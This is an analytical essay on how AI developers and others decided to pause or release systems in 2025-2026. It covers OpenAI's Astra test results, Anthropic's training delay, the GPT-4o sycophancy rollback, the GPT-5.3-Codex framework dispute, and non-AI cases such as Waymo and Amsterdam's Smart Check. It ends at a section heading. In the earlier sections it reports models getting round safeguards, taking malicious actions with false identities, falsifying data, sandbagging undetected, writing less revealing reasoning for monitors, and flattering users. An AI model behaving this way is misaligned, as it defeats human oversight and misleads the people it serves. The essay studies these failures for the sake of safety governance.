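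Other tests in the card did find failures. When models were denied access or met another barrier during office tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol looked for a way round it in 64 per cent of runs and Astra in 19 per cent. The stakes in these tasks were mostly low, and OpenAI ran them without the outer layers of protection. Even so, this result means the planted-target test can't be taken as proof that Astra always respects a boundary.

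OpenAI also tried to estimate how often Astra would misbehave in ordinary use. It took 54,218 tasks that employees had given to its coding agents and had Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol each redo the last step in a simulated workspace. A monitoring program looked for serious misbehaviour, meaning actions that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to. It flagged 34 of Astra's attempts and 73 of GPT-5.6 Sol's. In one of Astra's flagged attempts, the user wanted to deploy an emergency change from unreviewed code, and the model altered the safeguard blocking it.

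The rate of 34 in 54,218 is low, at about 0.06 per cent, but a million such tasks would produce around 630 flags. OpenAI cautions that its employees' tasks differ from its customers', so the comparison between the two models is probably more reliable than the rate itself. In 9.6 per cent of tasks, Astra's reasoning mentioned that it might be in a test, compared with 2.8 per cent for its predecessor. Excluding the tasks where either model mentioned this made little difference, and Astra still had about 57 per cent fewer serious flags. That check would miss tasks where a model suspected a test but did not write it down.

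### A better-behaved model that is harder to watch

At launch, OpenAI extended its internal monitoring to all outside use of Astra that involves tools, so that it did not rely on the model's behaviour alone. By its August estimate, the monitoring uses about 20 per cent as much computing power as the activity it monitors. OpenAI's willingness to commit those resources does not show how well the safeguard works, and the evidence of its effectiveness had become worse.

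Much of the monitoring relies on a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. Astra writes less of this reasoning than GPT-5.6 Sol did and more often leaves out the incriminating parts. It is also much better at controlling what it writes in its reasoning. Researchers asked models to solve a problem while following instructions about their reasoning, such as avoiding certain words. In passages of similar length, Astra followed the instructions 60.9 per cent of the time, compared with 16.1 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.7 per cent for an older model.

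When OpenAI told Astra to evade its monitors, the model could deliberately do badly on tests without being detected. In trials of hidden sabotage, a specialised monitor with access to both the model's reasoning and its actions caught almost all of the sabotage. But the monitoring system OpenAI uses in practice, which decides which alarms are urgent enough to call in the security team, sometimes gave the sabotage too low a priority. OpenAI found no sign that Astra could hide complicated reasoning in innocent-looking text, so tasks that need a lot of reasoning should remain easier to monitor.

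OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published at launch, disclosed this decline. The company released Astra anyway on the grounds that it breaks restrictions less often than its predecessor, leaving less misbehaviour for a monitor to catch. This is reasonable as long as the behaviour tests are sound. But if a model behaves well partly because it suspects it is being tested, the developer needs monitoring to discover how it behaves otherwise, and monitoring had weakened. OpenAI says it will not accept further decline "beyond a limit" without new ways to demonstrate alignment, but it has not said what the limit is.

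### What outside testers found

Three outside organisations tested Astra before its release, and OpenAI published summaries of their results in the system card.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, gave the least reassuring account. It placed Astra in simulated cybersecurity evaluations in which earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed to have been left on by mistake. In 60 of 499 runs (12 per cent), Astra took malicious actions against people and software outside the evaluation, including using false identities to deceive people. Nobody was harmed, because everything was simulated. When the instructions more explicitly ruled out internet access, this fell to 2 of 500 runs.

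Astra often considered in its reasoning whether a target was within the scope of its task, and then went ahead. It also often suspected that it was in a simulation, and was sometimes right. If it attacks only when it has correctly identified a simulation, the result is much less worrying. The institute did not know whether this was the case, and noted that other companies' models had wrongly described parts of their surroundings as simulated before causing real incidents.

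This test looks much like OpenAI's test with planted targets, yet one found no attacks and the other found dozens. The difference between 12 per cent and 0.4 per cent suggests that Astra obeys explicit limits much better than limits it has to infer. That supports OpenAI's claim about explicit restrictions but leaves a problem for ordinary use, because people rarely think to list everything an agent must not do.

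Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had only three days to test Astra. In one simulated research task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. However, Astra mentioned being in a test in 41 to 51 per cent of Apollo's samples, depending on how much it reasoned. Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour under these conditions were not substantial evidence either way.

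Gray Swan, a security testing company, examined whether instructions hidden in web pages or documents could hijack the model. With 15 attempts per scenario, the estimated attack success rate was 8.5 per cent for Astra and 27 per cent for its predecessor. This result supports the release most clearly of the three, though it concerns attacks on the model's users more than the severe harms that define Critical.

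Together with OpenAI's own tests, these results are good evidence that Astra was safer than GPT-5.6 Sol at a given task, but weaker evidence that it was safe enough. Astra could do more damage than its predecessor when it misbehaved. If the harm from each failure more than doubled, the overall risk would rise even if the rate of misbehaviour halved.

### Whether a partial pause was enough

OpenAI stopped only part of the work on Astra, although its framework requires it to halt further development of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards. On 7 August, Axios reported that OpenAI would "slow down" work on Astra until it had the right safeguards, which falls short of the required halt. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) said of OpenAI and Anthropic that "neither is stopping".

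OpenAI can reasonably argue that it complied because the duty to halt never took effect. It did not formally rate Astra as Critical until 1 September, and by then it had decided that the safeguards were sufficient. Before that date it had only an uncertain finding, and the framework has no rule for uncertain findings.

OpenAI decides when to make the finding, which weakens the argument. A developer could always avoid the halt by continuing development while it builds safeguards and confirming the rating only afterwards. There is no evidence that OpenAI delayed the finding on purpose, and building a new test and arranging expert assessments takes time. But a rule that takes effect only on a formal finding gives a company a reason to delay that finding. Applying the rule as soon as the company cannot rule out that its model has reached the threshold would fix this.

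If the rule had applied from 7 August, OpenAI would already have had security requirements, because it used them to decide what to pause. Its alignment requirements were vaguer. On 18 August it was still gathering what it called "more evidence of alignment" from smaller runs before it would restart the largest one. When it announced the restart, it said that new safety and security requirements were in place, but it did not say what the smaller runs had shown or what result would have kept the large run on hold. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether OpenAI met a condition for restarting that run or decided that it had waited long enough.

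OpenAI has a stronger case under the rule's purpose than under its wording. The danger during development is that somebody steals a Critical model or that it escapes and does harm. Working in a well-isolated, closely monitored environment reduces that danger, so a partial pause can provide most of the protection of a full one with much less disruption.

A partial halt, unlike a full one, works only if the developer correctly judges which work is dangerous. Before July, OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on activities other than evaluations, but the break-in came from an evaluation. For a model that may be Critical, it would be safer to stop everything and restart each activity once someone has checked it. OpenAI did roughly this with its research clusters after the break-in.

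OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical, but it didn't, which is harder to defend. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) noted that most of the framework dated back to 2023. OpenAI instead set out its requirements for Critical models in a series of announcements about one model, which it wrote while waiting to release that model. The requirements may be good, but OpenAI set them after it knew the model's test result.

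Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the non-profit Guidelight AI Standards, made a similar complaint to Fortune (2026). He called the temporary slowdowns a good first step but wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier, not just ad hoc decisions to slow down". He also thought serious preventative controls still seemed to be missing. OpenAI would presumably dispute the last point, since it had added isolation and monitoring, but neither would do much about a model that hides its intentions well.

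### Anthropic's pause after its own incidents

The day after OpenAI described its pauses, Axios reported Anthropic's position that its guardrails prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require a pause. Less than two weeks later, Anthropic disclosed that it had also paused some work. In July it had reported three incidents in which its models took unauthorised actions during evaluations. It then suspended outside cybersecurity evaluations of unreleased models and briefly suspended its own, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). For several weeks, it also stopped reinforcement learning on unreleased models in its higher-risk training environments. Most reinforcement learning had resumed by 1 September.

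Given this, Anthropic's August remark looks odd. Anthropic's pause was narrower than OpenAI's, but both companies stopped training because models had escaped their evaluations.

Suspending evaluations removes an immediate danger, because the models had misbehaved during them, but it also removes a source of information about what the models can do. If training continues during the suspension, the developer knows less and less about the model it is building. A suspension should therefore be short, or the developer should also stop the related training, as Anthropic partly did.

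### The delay of November 2026

Anthropic's next halt, a delay in pretraining, did not follow an incident or a failed capability test. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text and other data. On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had put off pretraining its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) describes the essay as a sequel to one from September that had called for a slowdown.

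Anthropic had decided that the next generation of models required better alignment and security than it had at the time, so it waited. In effect, it raised its own readiness threshold and fell short of it. The new requirement concerned Anthropic's protections rather than a particular model's abilities, so the company could apply it before the model existed. This is a good time to halt because there is no model to steal or misuse yet, and the company has not yet spent money on training it.

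Smaller-scale research continued during the delay, and customers kept their access to existing models. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that Anthropic moved more than 100 technical employees from improving its models to projects that included alignment. The transfer makes the six-week delay more likely to achieve something, because the delay would have changed little if the same people had done the same work on slightly smaller models.

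Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). As an experiment, it will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model in its own capabilities research. The three measures address different dangers. Delaying pretraining postpones the creation of a more capable model, and pausing releases keeps an existing one away from people who might misuse it. The 14-day wait gives staff some time to examine a model before they use it to help build its successor.

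The conditions for restarting are loose. Johnson (2026) reported in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* that Amodei said he could extend the delay "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January". Outsiders can watch for that date, but Anthropic decides whether its progress is satisfactory. The pause on releases has a clearer purpose but no end date. Anthropic could have made both conditions easier to check by naming, for example, the share of simulated thefts its security must stop or the share of harmful requests its filters must catch.

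Some observers doubted that the delay was real. A commenter on a LessWrong post by StanislavKrym (2026), *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, suggested that Anthropic might have finished pretraining one set of models and be using its computers for the later stages of their training, as it would have done anyway. Another replied that the company had taken several costly steps, including transferring staff. A third thought that an employee would expose a fake pause. None of them could check, and the suspicion is hard to dismiss because outsiders can't distinguish a deliberate pause from an ordinary gap between pretraining runs.

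*Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares rose on the news. This weakens the idea that a visible halt is a credible warning because it is expensive. Shares rise for many reasons, and investors may have thought that better security was worth a six-week delay. But if slowing down raises a company's value, a government or a rival can't infer from the slowdown that the company has seen something frightening.

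Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He still thinks a complete stop is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He believes careful developers can make AI's risks very small, and says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe AI could not be built safely.

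The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz disputes that belief in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026). He agrees that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, but considers even the best current safety practices "woefully inadequate" for superintelligence. Much of the value of the delay depends on who is right. Six weeks of work by another hundred people could matter a good deal if good engineering can make the next model safe. But if nobody yet knows how to make such a model safe, Anthropic will reach January with better security and the same basic problem, and its rule for restarting requires only that it be satisfied with its progress.

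The two main measures could also end at different times. Anthropic may resume pretraining in January while its filters are still too weak for a general release. It would then be building a more capable model while still considering the previous generation too risky for the public, and the gap between what the company has and what outsiders can examine would grow.

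## Releases that went ahead despite warnings

Most of the halts of 2026 followed warnings that were hard to ignore, such as a break-in at another company. Other warnings are easier to set aside, such as those from a tester who can't quantify the problem, a critic who reads the developer's rules differently, or a reporter with no say in the decision.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, that made it excessively flattering, or sycophantic. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, describe a user who jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it had potential. More seriously, the updated model validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

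OpenAI published two post-mortems. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, mainly blamed too much attention to short-term feedback, and the software developer Simon Willison (2025) criticised it as "relatively thin". The second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explained how the update came to be released. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including one that rewarded the model in training for answers that users had marked with a thumbs up. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had kept flattery in check.

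Before the launch, OpenAI had four kinds of evidence:

| Check | What it covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Offline tests | Sets of questions on maths, coding, chat and personality, but not sycophancy | Generally good |
| Safety tests | Mainly harm by malicious users, plus high-stakes topics such as suicide | Among the best of the candidate versions |
| User trial | Ratings, preferences and usage among a small number of users | Users liked it and came back more often |
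| Expert testers | Hands-on conversations with experienced staff | It "felt" slightly off |

A sycophancy test was within OpenAI's reach. Its published principles already discouraged flattery, and Anthropic had built such a test in 2022.

Accounts differ on how clear the experts' warning was. According to OpenAI, nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing, and some testers were more concerned about a change in tone and style. But employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had found the update too eager to validate users and had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. If the employees are right, the testers had identified the fault and only needed to measure it.

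Some experts were uneasy about an OpenAI update that had good scores. OpenAI released it anyway because the trial users liked it, and later admitted that this was "the wrong call".

The trial was poor evidence on this point because training had rewarded the model for earning a thumbs up and the trial also counted thumbs up, so a flattering model would do well in both. Suppose that one update in ten has a serious behavioural fault, and that experts are uneasy about 60 per cent of the faulty updates and 15 per cent of the sound ones. An update that makes experts uneasy then has a 31 per cent chance of being faulty. Suppose also that trial users like 90 per cent of faulty updates, because the fault is flattery, but only 60 per cent of sound ones. A good trial then raises the chance of a fault from 31 to 40 per cent. These rates are invented, but they illustrate how OpenAI could have been reassured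 by a result that should have increased its concern.

### The rollback and the new release rules

The update reached all users on Friday 25 April, and by Sunday OpenAI could see something was wrong. Late that night, staff changed the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation) to reduce the flattery quickly. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Some users had the update for up to five days.

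The previous version was also sycophantic to some degree. OpenAI's first post-mortem described that version's behaviour as more balanced, but Sam Altman wrote publicly that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic, which included the March version OpenAI had just restored. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the company didn't want to lose that version's gains in maths, science and coding by going back further.

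OpenAI also promised to change how it approves releases:

- Deception, hallucination (making things up), unreliability and personality problems can block a launch. Previously, OpenAI had used its tests for deception and hallucination more to track progress.
- Each launch needs explicit approval of the model's behaviour, and a warning without numbers can block it even if the user trial goes well.
- The standard checks before release include tests for sycophancy.
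- Some updates go first to volunteers who want to give feedback.
- OpenAI announces even subtle updates and lists their known limitations.

The second change deals most directly with what went wrong in April, but it is vague. OpenAI did not say how much unease is enough to stop a launch, and it did not give the testers a veto, so the people who preferred the user numbers in April could do so again.

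Later releases suggest that OpenAI got better at catching sycophancy. GPT-5, which became the default model in August 2025, validated users less and challenged delusional thinking. Common Sense Media and psychiatrists at Stanford found GPT-5 better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems, though it still missed harmful patterns in long conversations.

A less flattering model does not show whether OpenAI now listens to its testers when users are happy, because the new sycophancy tests could have caught the fault without the testers. A launch that OpenAI held back because its testers objected, despite a successful user trial, would be better evidence. The company also remained under commercial pressure. In October 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told staff that the safer model wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo that set a goal of 5 per cent more daily users by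 the end of the year.

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI admitted that releasing the GPT-4o update was a mistake, but it has defended its release on 5 February 2026 of GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software and the first it treated as High for cybersecurity. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the model reached the thresholds on all three of the company's hacking benchmarks. On simulated networks, it succeeded in 80 per cent of the scenarios, compared with 53 per cent for its predecessor. OpenAI considers such scores necessary but not sufficient for a High rating, but it could not rule out that the model had reached that level, so it applied the rating as a precaution.

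OpenAI added safeguards against misuse, including identity checks for people who often used the model's riskier hacking abilities. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that the company had left out the safeguards its framework required against misalignment, in which a model acts against its developer's intentions. Nolan (2026) notes in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that OpenAI could face fines if the allegation were true, because California's SB 53 requires large developers to follow their published safety frameworks.

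The dispute turns on one row of a table in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. The row covers High cyber capability, and two of its columns matter here:

- The safeguards column requires "safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment" for large-scale internal deployment. It sets no further condition.
- The risk column describes models that could get round OpenAI's own controls "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, which is the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as a cyberattack, without human direction.

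The Midas Project read the safeguards column as written. OpenAI applied the risk column's condition to the safeguards column as well, so that a model would need the safeguards only if it also had long-range autonomy, and argued that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked that autonomy. In the system card, OpenAI acknowledged that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and promised to clarify it in a future version.

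On balance, the framework's wording favours the Midas Project's reading. OpenAI's reading has some logic, since a model that can't work alone for long is less likely to escape its developer's controls. But it would make the cyber rule largely redundant, because a second table in the framework already appears to require a report on misalignment safeguards for any model that combines long-range autonomy with a High rating in any category. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, the critique from April 2025, had also described cybersecurity as the only category that triggered safeguards of this kind, ten months before anyone had a stake in how the rule was read.

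Even on OpenAI's own reading, it needed to know that the model lacked long-range autonomy. It had no robust test for this, so it relied on substitutes and its experts' judgement. Some evidence suggested otherwise. US government testers saw the model make progress on difficult hacking tasks over tens of hours, and OpenAI thought the results on simulated networks suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". Apollo Research scored the model at 0.88 out of 1 for its ability to sabotage AI research when told to, up from 0.75 for GPT-5.2, and warned that such gains may weaken safety arguments that rest mainly on what a model can't do.

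OpenAI applied the burden of proof inconsistently to GPT-5.3-Codex. It added some safeguards because it was unsure about the model's hacking ability, but left others out because it was unsure about the model's autonomy. The evidence does not prove that the model could have carried out an attack alone, and Apollo found little covert deception.

OpenAI needed the exemption because its existing safeguards would not have satisfied the rule. It monitored the model's internal use, but not in real time, so the monitoring could not prevent harm. The company conceded that this monitoring would not have been adequate for a report on the safety of internal deployment.

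OpenAI's case is also weakened because it published its interpretation in the document that accompanied the release, when it already knew that the model would be rated High. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI safety advocacy group, objected that OpenAI had neither admitted departing from its plan nor updated the plan before the release.

No official ruling on the dispute appears to have followed. In February the California Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny that it was investigating. It sued OpenAI in November, but over the Hugging Face break-in. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on state laws against unfair competition and public nuisance, and alleges among other things that OpenAI failed to follow its own internal policies. An OpenAI spokesman told Boone (2026, *California sues OpenAI,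 seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*) that the suit appeared to single out the company over a challenge every major AI lab had identified.

The break-in also gave the Midas Project a new argument. Its founder, Tyler Johnston, said the model responsible clearly had long-range autonomy and asked where the safeguards were now, according to *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has crossed its own red lines* (Nolan, 2026). The attack involved newer models, so it does not show whether GPT-5.3-Codex needed the safeguards in February, but it suggests that OpenAI could not have relied on the exemption for more than a few months.

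The disputed wording still seems to be in force. But OpenAI now designates its Frontier Governance Framework as the one it must follow under California's law, so violating the disputed rule might no longer be illegal by itself.

### New York City's MyCity chatbot

New York City launched its MyCity chatbot in October 2023 to answer business owners' questions about local rules. In March 2024, reporters at The Markup, a technology news site, found that the chatbot was advising people to break the law. It said that shops could refuse cash and that employers could take a share of their workers' tips. When ten Markup staff members asked whether landlords had to accept tenants with housing vouchers, it wrongly told all ten that landlords did not.

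Mayor Eric Adams admitted that some answers were wrong but kept the chatbot online. He argued that people develop new technology by putting it into use and fixing the problems, and that giving up at the first fault would be timid. The city also pointed to the thousands of people who had received accurate answers, and added a warning that the chatbot did not give legal advice.

The thousands of good answers were a weak defence, because ten people in a row had reproduced the fault. The city could have stopped the chatbot from answering questions about housing and wages while it looked for the cause, and left the rest running. The warning was not much better as a defence, because a business owner who has to check every answer gains little from asking, and a tenant turned away by a landlord never sees the warning.

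The chatbot stayed online for almost two more years. In January 2026 the new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, announced he would shut it down, calling it practically unusable and a waste of money when the city had a budget gap to close.

### Why the warnings did not stop the releases

There were four reasons the warnings did not stop these releases, and each needs a different remedy. None involved concealing a failed test.

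OpenAI's experts were uneasy about GPT-4o, but the company did not treat their impressions as a readiness test and had no rule for how a bad impression should affect the launch. Impressions can serve as a test without being turned into scores. For example, ten testers could each record a verdict before seeing the results of the user trial, and three objections would be enough to hold the release.

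The good results then outweighed the warning. One unfavourable result can matter more than ten favourable ones, because it may come from the only check that could detect the fault. Before weighing the results against each other, a review group should ask whether each good result would have looked any worse if the suspected fault were real. The GPT-4o user trial would probably have looked just as good with the fault present.

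With GPT-5.3-Codex, the problem was an ambiguous rule. OpenAI accepted that the model might be dangerous but denied that this required the extra safeguards. More testing of the model's hacking ability would not have helped, because nobody disputed the High rating. A developer could commit to following the stricter reading of any unclear rule until it has published a new version of that rule. The developer would sometimes build unnecessary safeguards, but would have a reason to fix unclear rules before a release depends on them.

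The people who saw the danger also had no authority to stop the release. OpenAI's testers could only object, and The Markup could only publish. Adams and OpenAI's leaders did have that authority, but they had no obligation to act on a warning or answer it. One remedy is to let testers delay a release for, say, three days while the person in charge replies to their objection in writing. OpenAI had released only five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, so a three-day delay would have slowed it little.

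### When releasing and correcting is defensible

Adams had a point, because tests do miss faults that appear in use. OpenAI made a similar argument after the GPT-4o update. Its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) gives a good example, an internal model that could work alone for very long periods. During limited, monitored use by staff, the model misbehaved in ways that the existing tests had not caught. OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests based on what it had seen, strengthened the model and its safeguards, and then restored access. The pause is some evidence that the company now treats bad behaviour as a reason to stop, as it promised in 2025.

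The size of a release matters as much as the speed of the correction. Suppose a faulty update reaches 100 million people a day and seriously harms one in a million of them. If the developer withdraws it after four days, the update will have harmed 400 people. A trial on 1 per cent of those users could run for four weeks and harm 28.

A small trial helps only if someone is looking for the right kind of harm. OpenAI first tried the GPT-4o update on a small number of users and learned that they liked it, but it was not then searching conversations for signs of self-harm or psychological distress. The company learned of the update's flattery quickly because some users found it ridiculous and complained, whereas those who believed it had no reason to. Similarly, a landlord who illegally refuses a housing voucher on a chatbot's advice is unlikely to report the mistake to the city.

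Monitoring can also have gaps that its operator doesn't know about. OpenAI announced the Hugging Face break-in on 21 July 2026, the day after it published its account of the long-running model. According to California's complaint, OpenAI says it learned it had lost control of its agents only when Hugging Face told it, days after the attack.

The operator must also be able to undo the harm, or at least stop it. Restoring the March version of GPT-4o removed the worst of the flattery but left a milder form in place. Some harm is irreversible, however good the older version is. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that The New York Times found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, including three who died. These cases show the kind of harm that a rollback can come too late to prevent, but they do not measure the damage done by the April update,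 because they are not limited to the few days it was in use.

Releasing and correcting is therefore a sound policy when few people are exposed and the operator is watching for the relevant harm and can reverse it. The policy is much harder to defend once someone has reported a specific fault, because the operator can investigate the report without exposing more people. Adams's argument was reasonable when the chatbot launched, but not after ten people had received the same unlawful answer. OpenAI could have asked its uneasy testers for examples and looked for a pattern, which would probably have taken less than the five days it spent releasing and withdrawing the update.

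## Failed tests in driverless cars, public services and company pilots

Alphabet's driverless taxi company, Waymo, also releases software and corrects it afterwards, since it sends new versions to cars that already carry passengers. But it sets targets before each release review, limits how far and how fast new software spreads, and can suspend the service at any time. Driverless-car firms can also compare their cars with human drivers, who have driven billions of miles and left records of their crashes. Frontier developers have no such obvious standard of comparison.

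Even so, the industry has not agreed on how safe driverless vehicles must be. *In the Driver's Seat* (2026), a study of testing at several driverless-vehicle companies, found few common acceptance criteria or comparable benchmarks. One participant used structured safety arguments but still found it hard to say what overall level of safety was acceptable, because that may require ethical, legal and organisational judgement.

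### Waymo's twelve release criteria

According to Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* (2025), the company holds a readiness review before it deploys a safety-relevant software update, moves into a new area or introduces a new vehicle. Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues (2025), in *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk*, explain how the review works. All of them work for Waymo. The review applies twelve criteria:

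| Criterion | What Waymo checks |
|---|---|
| System safety | Whether engineers have analysed hazards from malfunctions, design gaps and foreseeable misuse, and dealt with those above the risk target |
| Cybersecurity | How easily someone could attack the service, and how much harm would follow |
| Verification and validation | Whether the system passes an explicit check for each requirement, and how risky any unmet requirements are |
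| Collision avoidance | How well the car avoids crashes that other road users start, compared with a benchmark such as a model of an attentive driver |
| Predicted collision risk | Expected crashes per million miles at each level of severity, compared with human drivers |
| Impeded progress | How often cars stop improperly, drive too slowly or get stranded |
| Rules of the road | How reliably the car obeys traffic law |
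| Vulnerable road users | How the car behaves near pedestrians, cyclists, scooter riders and motorcyclists |
| High-severity assessment | How the car performs in situations that could badly injure someone, and how often staff still discover new ones |
| Conservative severity estimates | Whether staff have resolved every relevant bug, judging each by its worst plausible outcome |
| Risk management | Whether staff have reviewed and approved every risk that remains above "very low", and met the deadlines for resolving it |
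| Field safety | Whether staff watch for new dangers on the road and act on them, if necessary by suspending the service |

A release can miss some of these criteria because the car drives badly, and others because staff haven't finished the analysis.

Waymo sets or reconfirms its targets before each round of evaluation. The paper describes what Waymo looks at but leaves out the numerical targets, on the grounds that the industry and regulators must first agree what to measure. Readers therefore can't tell what result would stop a release.

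Three groups at Waymo share the release decision. The owner of each evaluation method recommends the target, runs the evaluation and reports on the release. A steering committee of senior leaders reviews the reports and drafts a recommendation. The Safety Board approves the targets at the start and the release at the end. A separate team writes the safety case, and another internal reviewer checks it for bias. All these people work for Waymo, but a regulator can step in, as California's did in 2023 when it suspended the permits of Waymo's rival Cruise.

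### When a release misses one criterion

Waymo has no formula for turning the twelve results into a verdict. The steering committee and the board weigh them together, because nobody can yet combine such different risks into a single number. No criterion automatically outranks the others, and Favarò and colleagues write that a single failing indicator seldom shows that a risk is unreasonable. A single event can still block a release or restrict cars already on the road. Favarò and colleagues report that both have happened but give no details.

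Requiring a release to meet all twelve criteria could block many sound releases by chance. If a sound release had a 5 per cent chance of missing each criterion, independently of the others, it would miss at least one 46 per cent of the time (1 − 0.95^12). Using judgement avoids many of these false alarms, and a hard block on the gravest faults would still stop the committee from explaining those faults away.

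The Safety Board can also approve a release with limits. It can exclude conditions that are new to the system, such as denser fog, and introduce the software in stages. It can also cap the miles the fleet may drive and decide how to divide them between cities.

A mileage cap works better when a release misses its target for stranded cars than when it misses one for serious injuries. If a release strands two cars in every 100,000 miles against a target of one, halving the mileage brings the number of blocked streets back to the planned level. Each passenger is still twice as likely to get stuck as intended, but that is mostly an annoyance. If the release misses its injury target by the same margin, passengers and pedestrians still face twice the intended risk per mile under a cap, so the cap is a poor substitute for a repair.

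### A halt and a recall in December 2025

On 20 December 2025 a power cut put out traffic lights in a large part of San Francisco. Many Waymo cars stopped at junctions and blocked traffic. Waymo suspended its service in the city that evening and resumed it the next day.

Waymo says its cars treat a dead traffic light as a four-way stop, and that they crossed more than 7,000 dead lights that day. But the cars sometimes request confirmation from remote staff, and so many requests arrived at once that the responses came too slowly. A test with one car at one dead light would not have revealed this, because the delay came from many cars needing help at the same time.

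Waymo announced software changes only after service had resumed, so it ended the halt because the power cut was ending, not because engineers had fixed the fault. Resuming then was reasonable, since large power cuts are rare and the cars drove well without one. It would have been much less reasonable if an everyday event had triggered the fault.

The same month, Waymo recalled the software in more than 3,000 cars because some had illegally passed school buses that had stopped for children. In the United States, a recall is a formal notice of a safety defect and its remedy, and does not necessarily take cars off the road. The remedy here was a software update that Waymo had already sent out in November. The school district in Austin, Texas, had counted 19 violations since the start of the school year and reported that some came after Waymo said it had updated the software. The district asked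 Waymo to stop driving at the times when children board and leave buses, but Waymo declined.

The low rate of serious crashes that Waymo could cite is evidence about predicted collision risk, but the violations concerned the rules of the road and children on foot. The violations after the update were in effect a failed retest. Halting service for a few hours a day in one city would have been a small burden on Waymo.

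### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Public agencies often lack a measure of harm as clear as Waymo's crash counts. People can disagree about whether an official has treated someone fairly, even when they agree on every number.

Amsterdam built Smart Check, a model that picked out welfare applications for investigation. The Dutch had reason to be careful. *The Limits of Ethical AI*, by the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports, recounts an earlier scandal in which an algorithm played a leading part and the authorities falsely accused tens of thousands of families of childcare benefit fraud. Amsterdam hired consultants, tested its model for bias and consulted a council of welfare recipients, who sharply criticised the project. It also cooperated with an investigation by Lighthouse, MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw.

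Amsterdam wanted to investigate fewer welfare applications and have a larger share of those investigations end in rejection. According to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, the model calculated a risk score from 15 pieces of information and flagged any application that scored above 0.56. None of these explicitly stated the applicant's gender or ethnic background. Investigators could demand bank statements, summon applicants to meetings and visit their homes, so a wrong flag could harm applicants even if they eventually got the money.

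City staff had to choose what "fair" meant before they could test for it. The results for the first version of the model show why the choice matters:

| Measure | What it compares | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity | Share of all applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| False positive share | Share of all applicants wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| False positive rate | Share flagged among those who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
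| False discovery rate | Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model's results were worse for non-Dutch applicants on the first three measures, but worse for Dutch applicants on the fourth, the share of flags that were mistaken. These figures imply that, by the city's own labels, about 47 per cent of the Dutch applications and 60 per cent of the non-Dutch ones needed investigation. When the underlying rates differ, narrowing the gap on one measure tends to widen it on another.

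The city chose the false positive share as its measure because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. It then ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022, and experts re-examined the flagged ones, with no consequences for the applicants. By this measure, people without Dutch citizenship were 30 per cent more likely to be wrongly flagged than citizens. People with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as people with a Western nationality. Caseworkers were also biased, but against women and Dutch nationals.

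To correct the model, staff changed how much each past case counted in its training. Among applications that had needed investigation, they gave more weight to applicants with Western nationalities and less to the others, and they did the reverse among applications that hadn't. The gap between Western and non-Western applicants almost vanished. In internal tests, the model was also 20 per cent more accurate than caseworkers, according to MIT Technology Review's account, which the Pulitzer Center republished. But the model was already more likely to wrongly flag full-time parents than other applicants, and the correction widened that gap.

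### What happened in the live pilot

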